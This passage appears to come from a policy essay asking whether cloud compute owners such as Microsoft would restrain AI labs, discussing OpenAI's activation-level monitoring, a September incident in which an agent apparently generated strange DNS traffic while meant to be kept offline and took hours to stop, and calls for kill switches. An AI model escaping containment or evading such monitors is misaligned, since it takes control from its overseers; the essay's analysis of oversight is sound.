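A cloud company could have done little by itself about the September incident. OpenAI's monitoring system, as described in August, inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and sends anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it monitors. A cloud company normally can't inspect a customer's model this way. It might have noticed strange DNS traffic, but it would also have needed to know that OpenAI wanted this agent kept offline.

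OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run had not stopped automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have. An outside company that could shut the run down might have helped if someone at OpenAI had called it.

The pauses are good evidence that a lab's executives sometimes slow down without an outsider forcing them to, but the pauses can't show whether an owner would stop executives who wanted to continue. OpenAI's leaders also set the conditions for resuming and decided when they had met those conditions.

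Microsoft had a commercial interest in a short delay. On 3 September it began offering Astra to selected customers, and Nadella posted that he was "excited to see early customers already using Astra on Azure", according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Heads For Weekly Drop*. (The large run that OpenAI had restarted six days earlier was for later versions of Astra, so this release did not depend on it.)

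Nadella has nevertheless publicly supported more caution. On 13 September he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and said that a "handful of entities" could not be allowed to control superintelligence, Raj reported. In an October post he called for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorised person shut down a model in the middle of a task. In the same post, quoted in Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, he urged companies to treat AI models as possible insider threats and to have independent controls and audits. His advice was for companies that use AI, and he did not offer to stop a lab's training run on Azure.

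He also wrote that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He was writing about AI models, but the same principle could apply to compute. Microsoft would then supply whoever lawfully ran OpenAI and stay out of disputes over its leadership. In November 2023, however, Nadella was suggesting directors for OpenAI's board.

### How much one case can prove

The 2023 crisis shows that a compute owner will not always side with a lab's overseers against its executives, but it doesn't establish that owners will always support the executives. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and largest investor, and relied on OpenAI's models for its own products. An owner that only rented out servers would have had much less reason to hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft might also have stayed neutral if the board had explained itself well.

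Microsoft's other dealings with AI labs add a little evidence, although they involve the same company and many of the same executives. Microsoft turned down OpenAI's request for servers in 2017 because of the cost. The CMA later found that Microsoft's conduct as a compute supplier had limited what OpenAI could sell. Microsoft has therefore restrained OpenAI at other times, but its known reasons were commercial. Owners may sometimes restrain labs privately for safety reasons, since a cloud company that talked a customer out of a dangerous training run would have little reason to announce it.

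A fairer test of the hopeful argument that owners of computing power will restrain the people who run AI labs would be a case in which a lab's models had harmed the owner's customers, the owner had seen the evidence, and the lab's chief executive still refused to stop. Microsoft did not face a situation like that in 2023.
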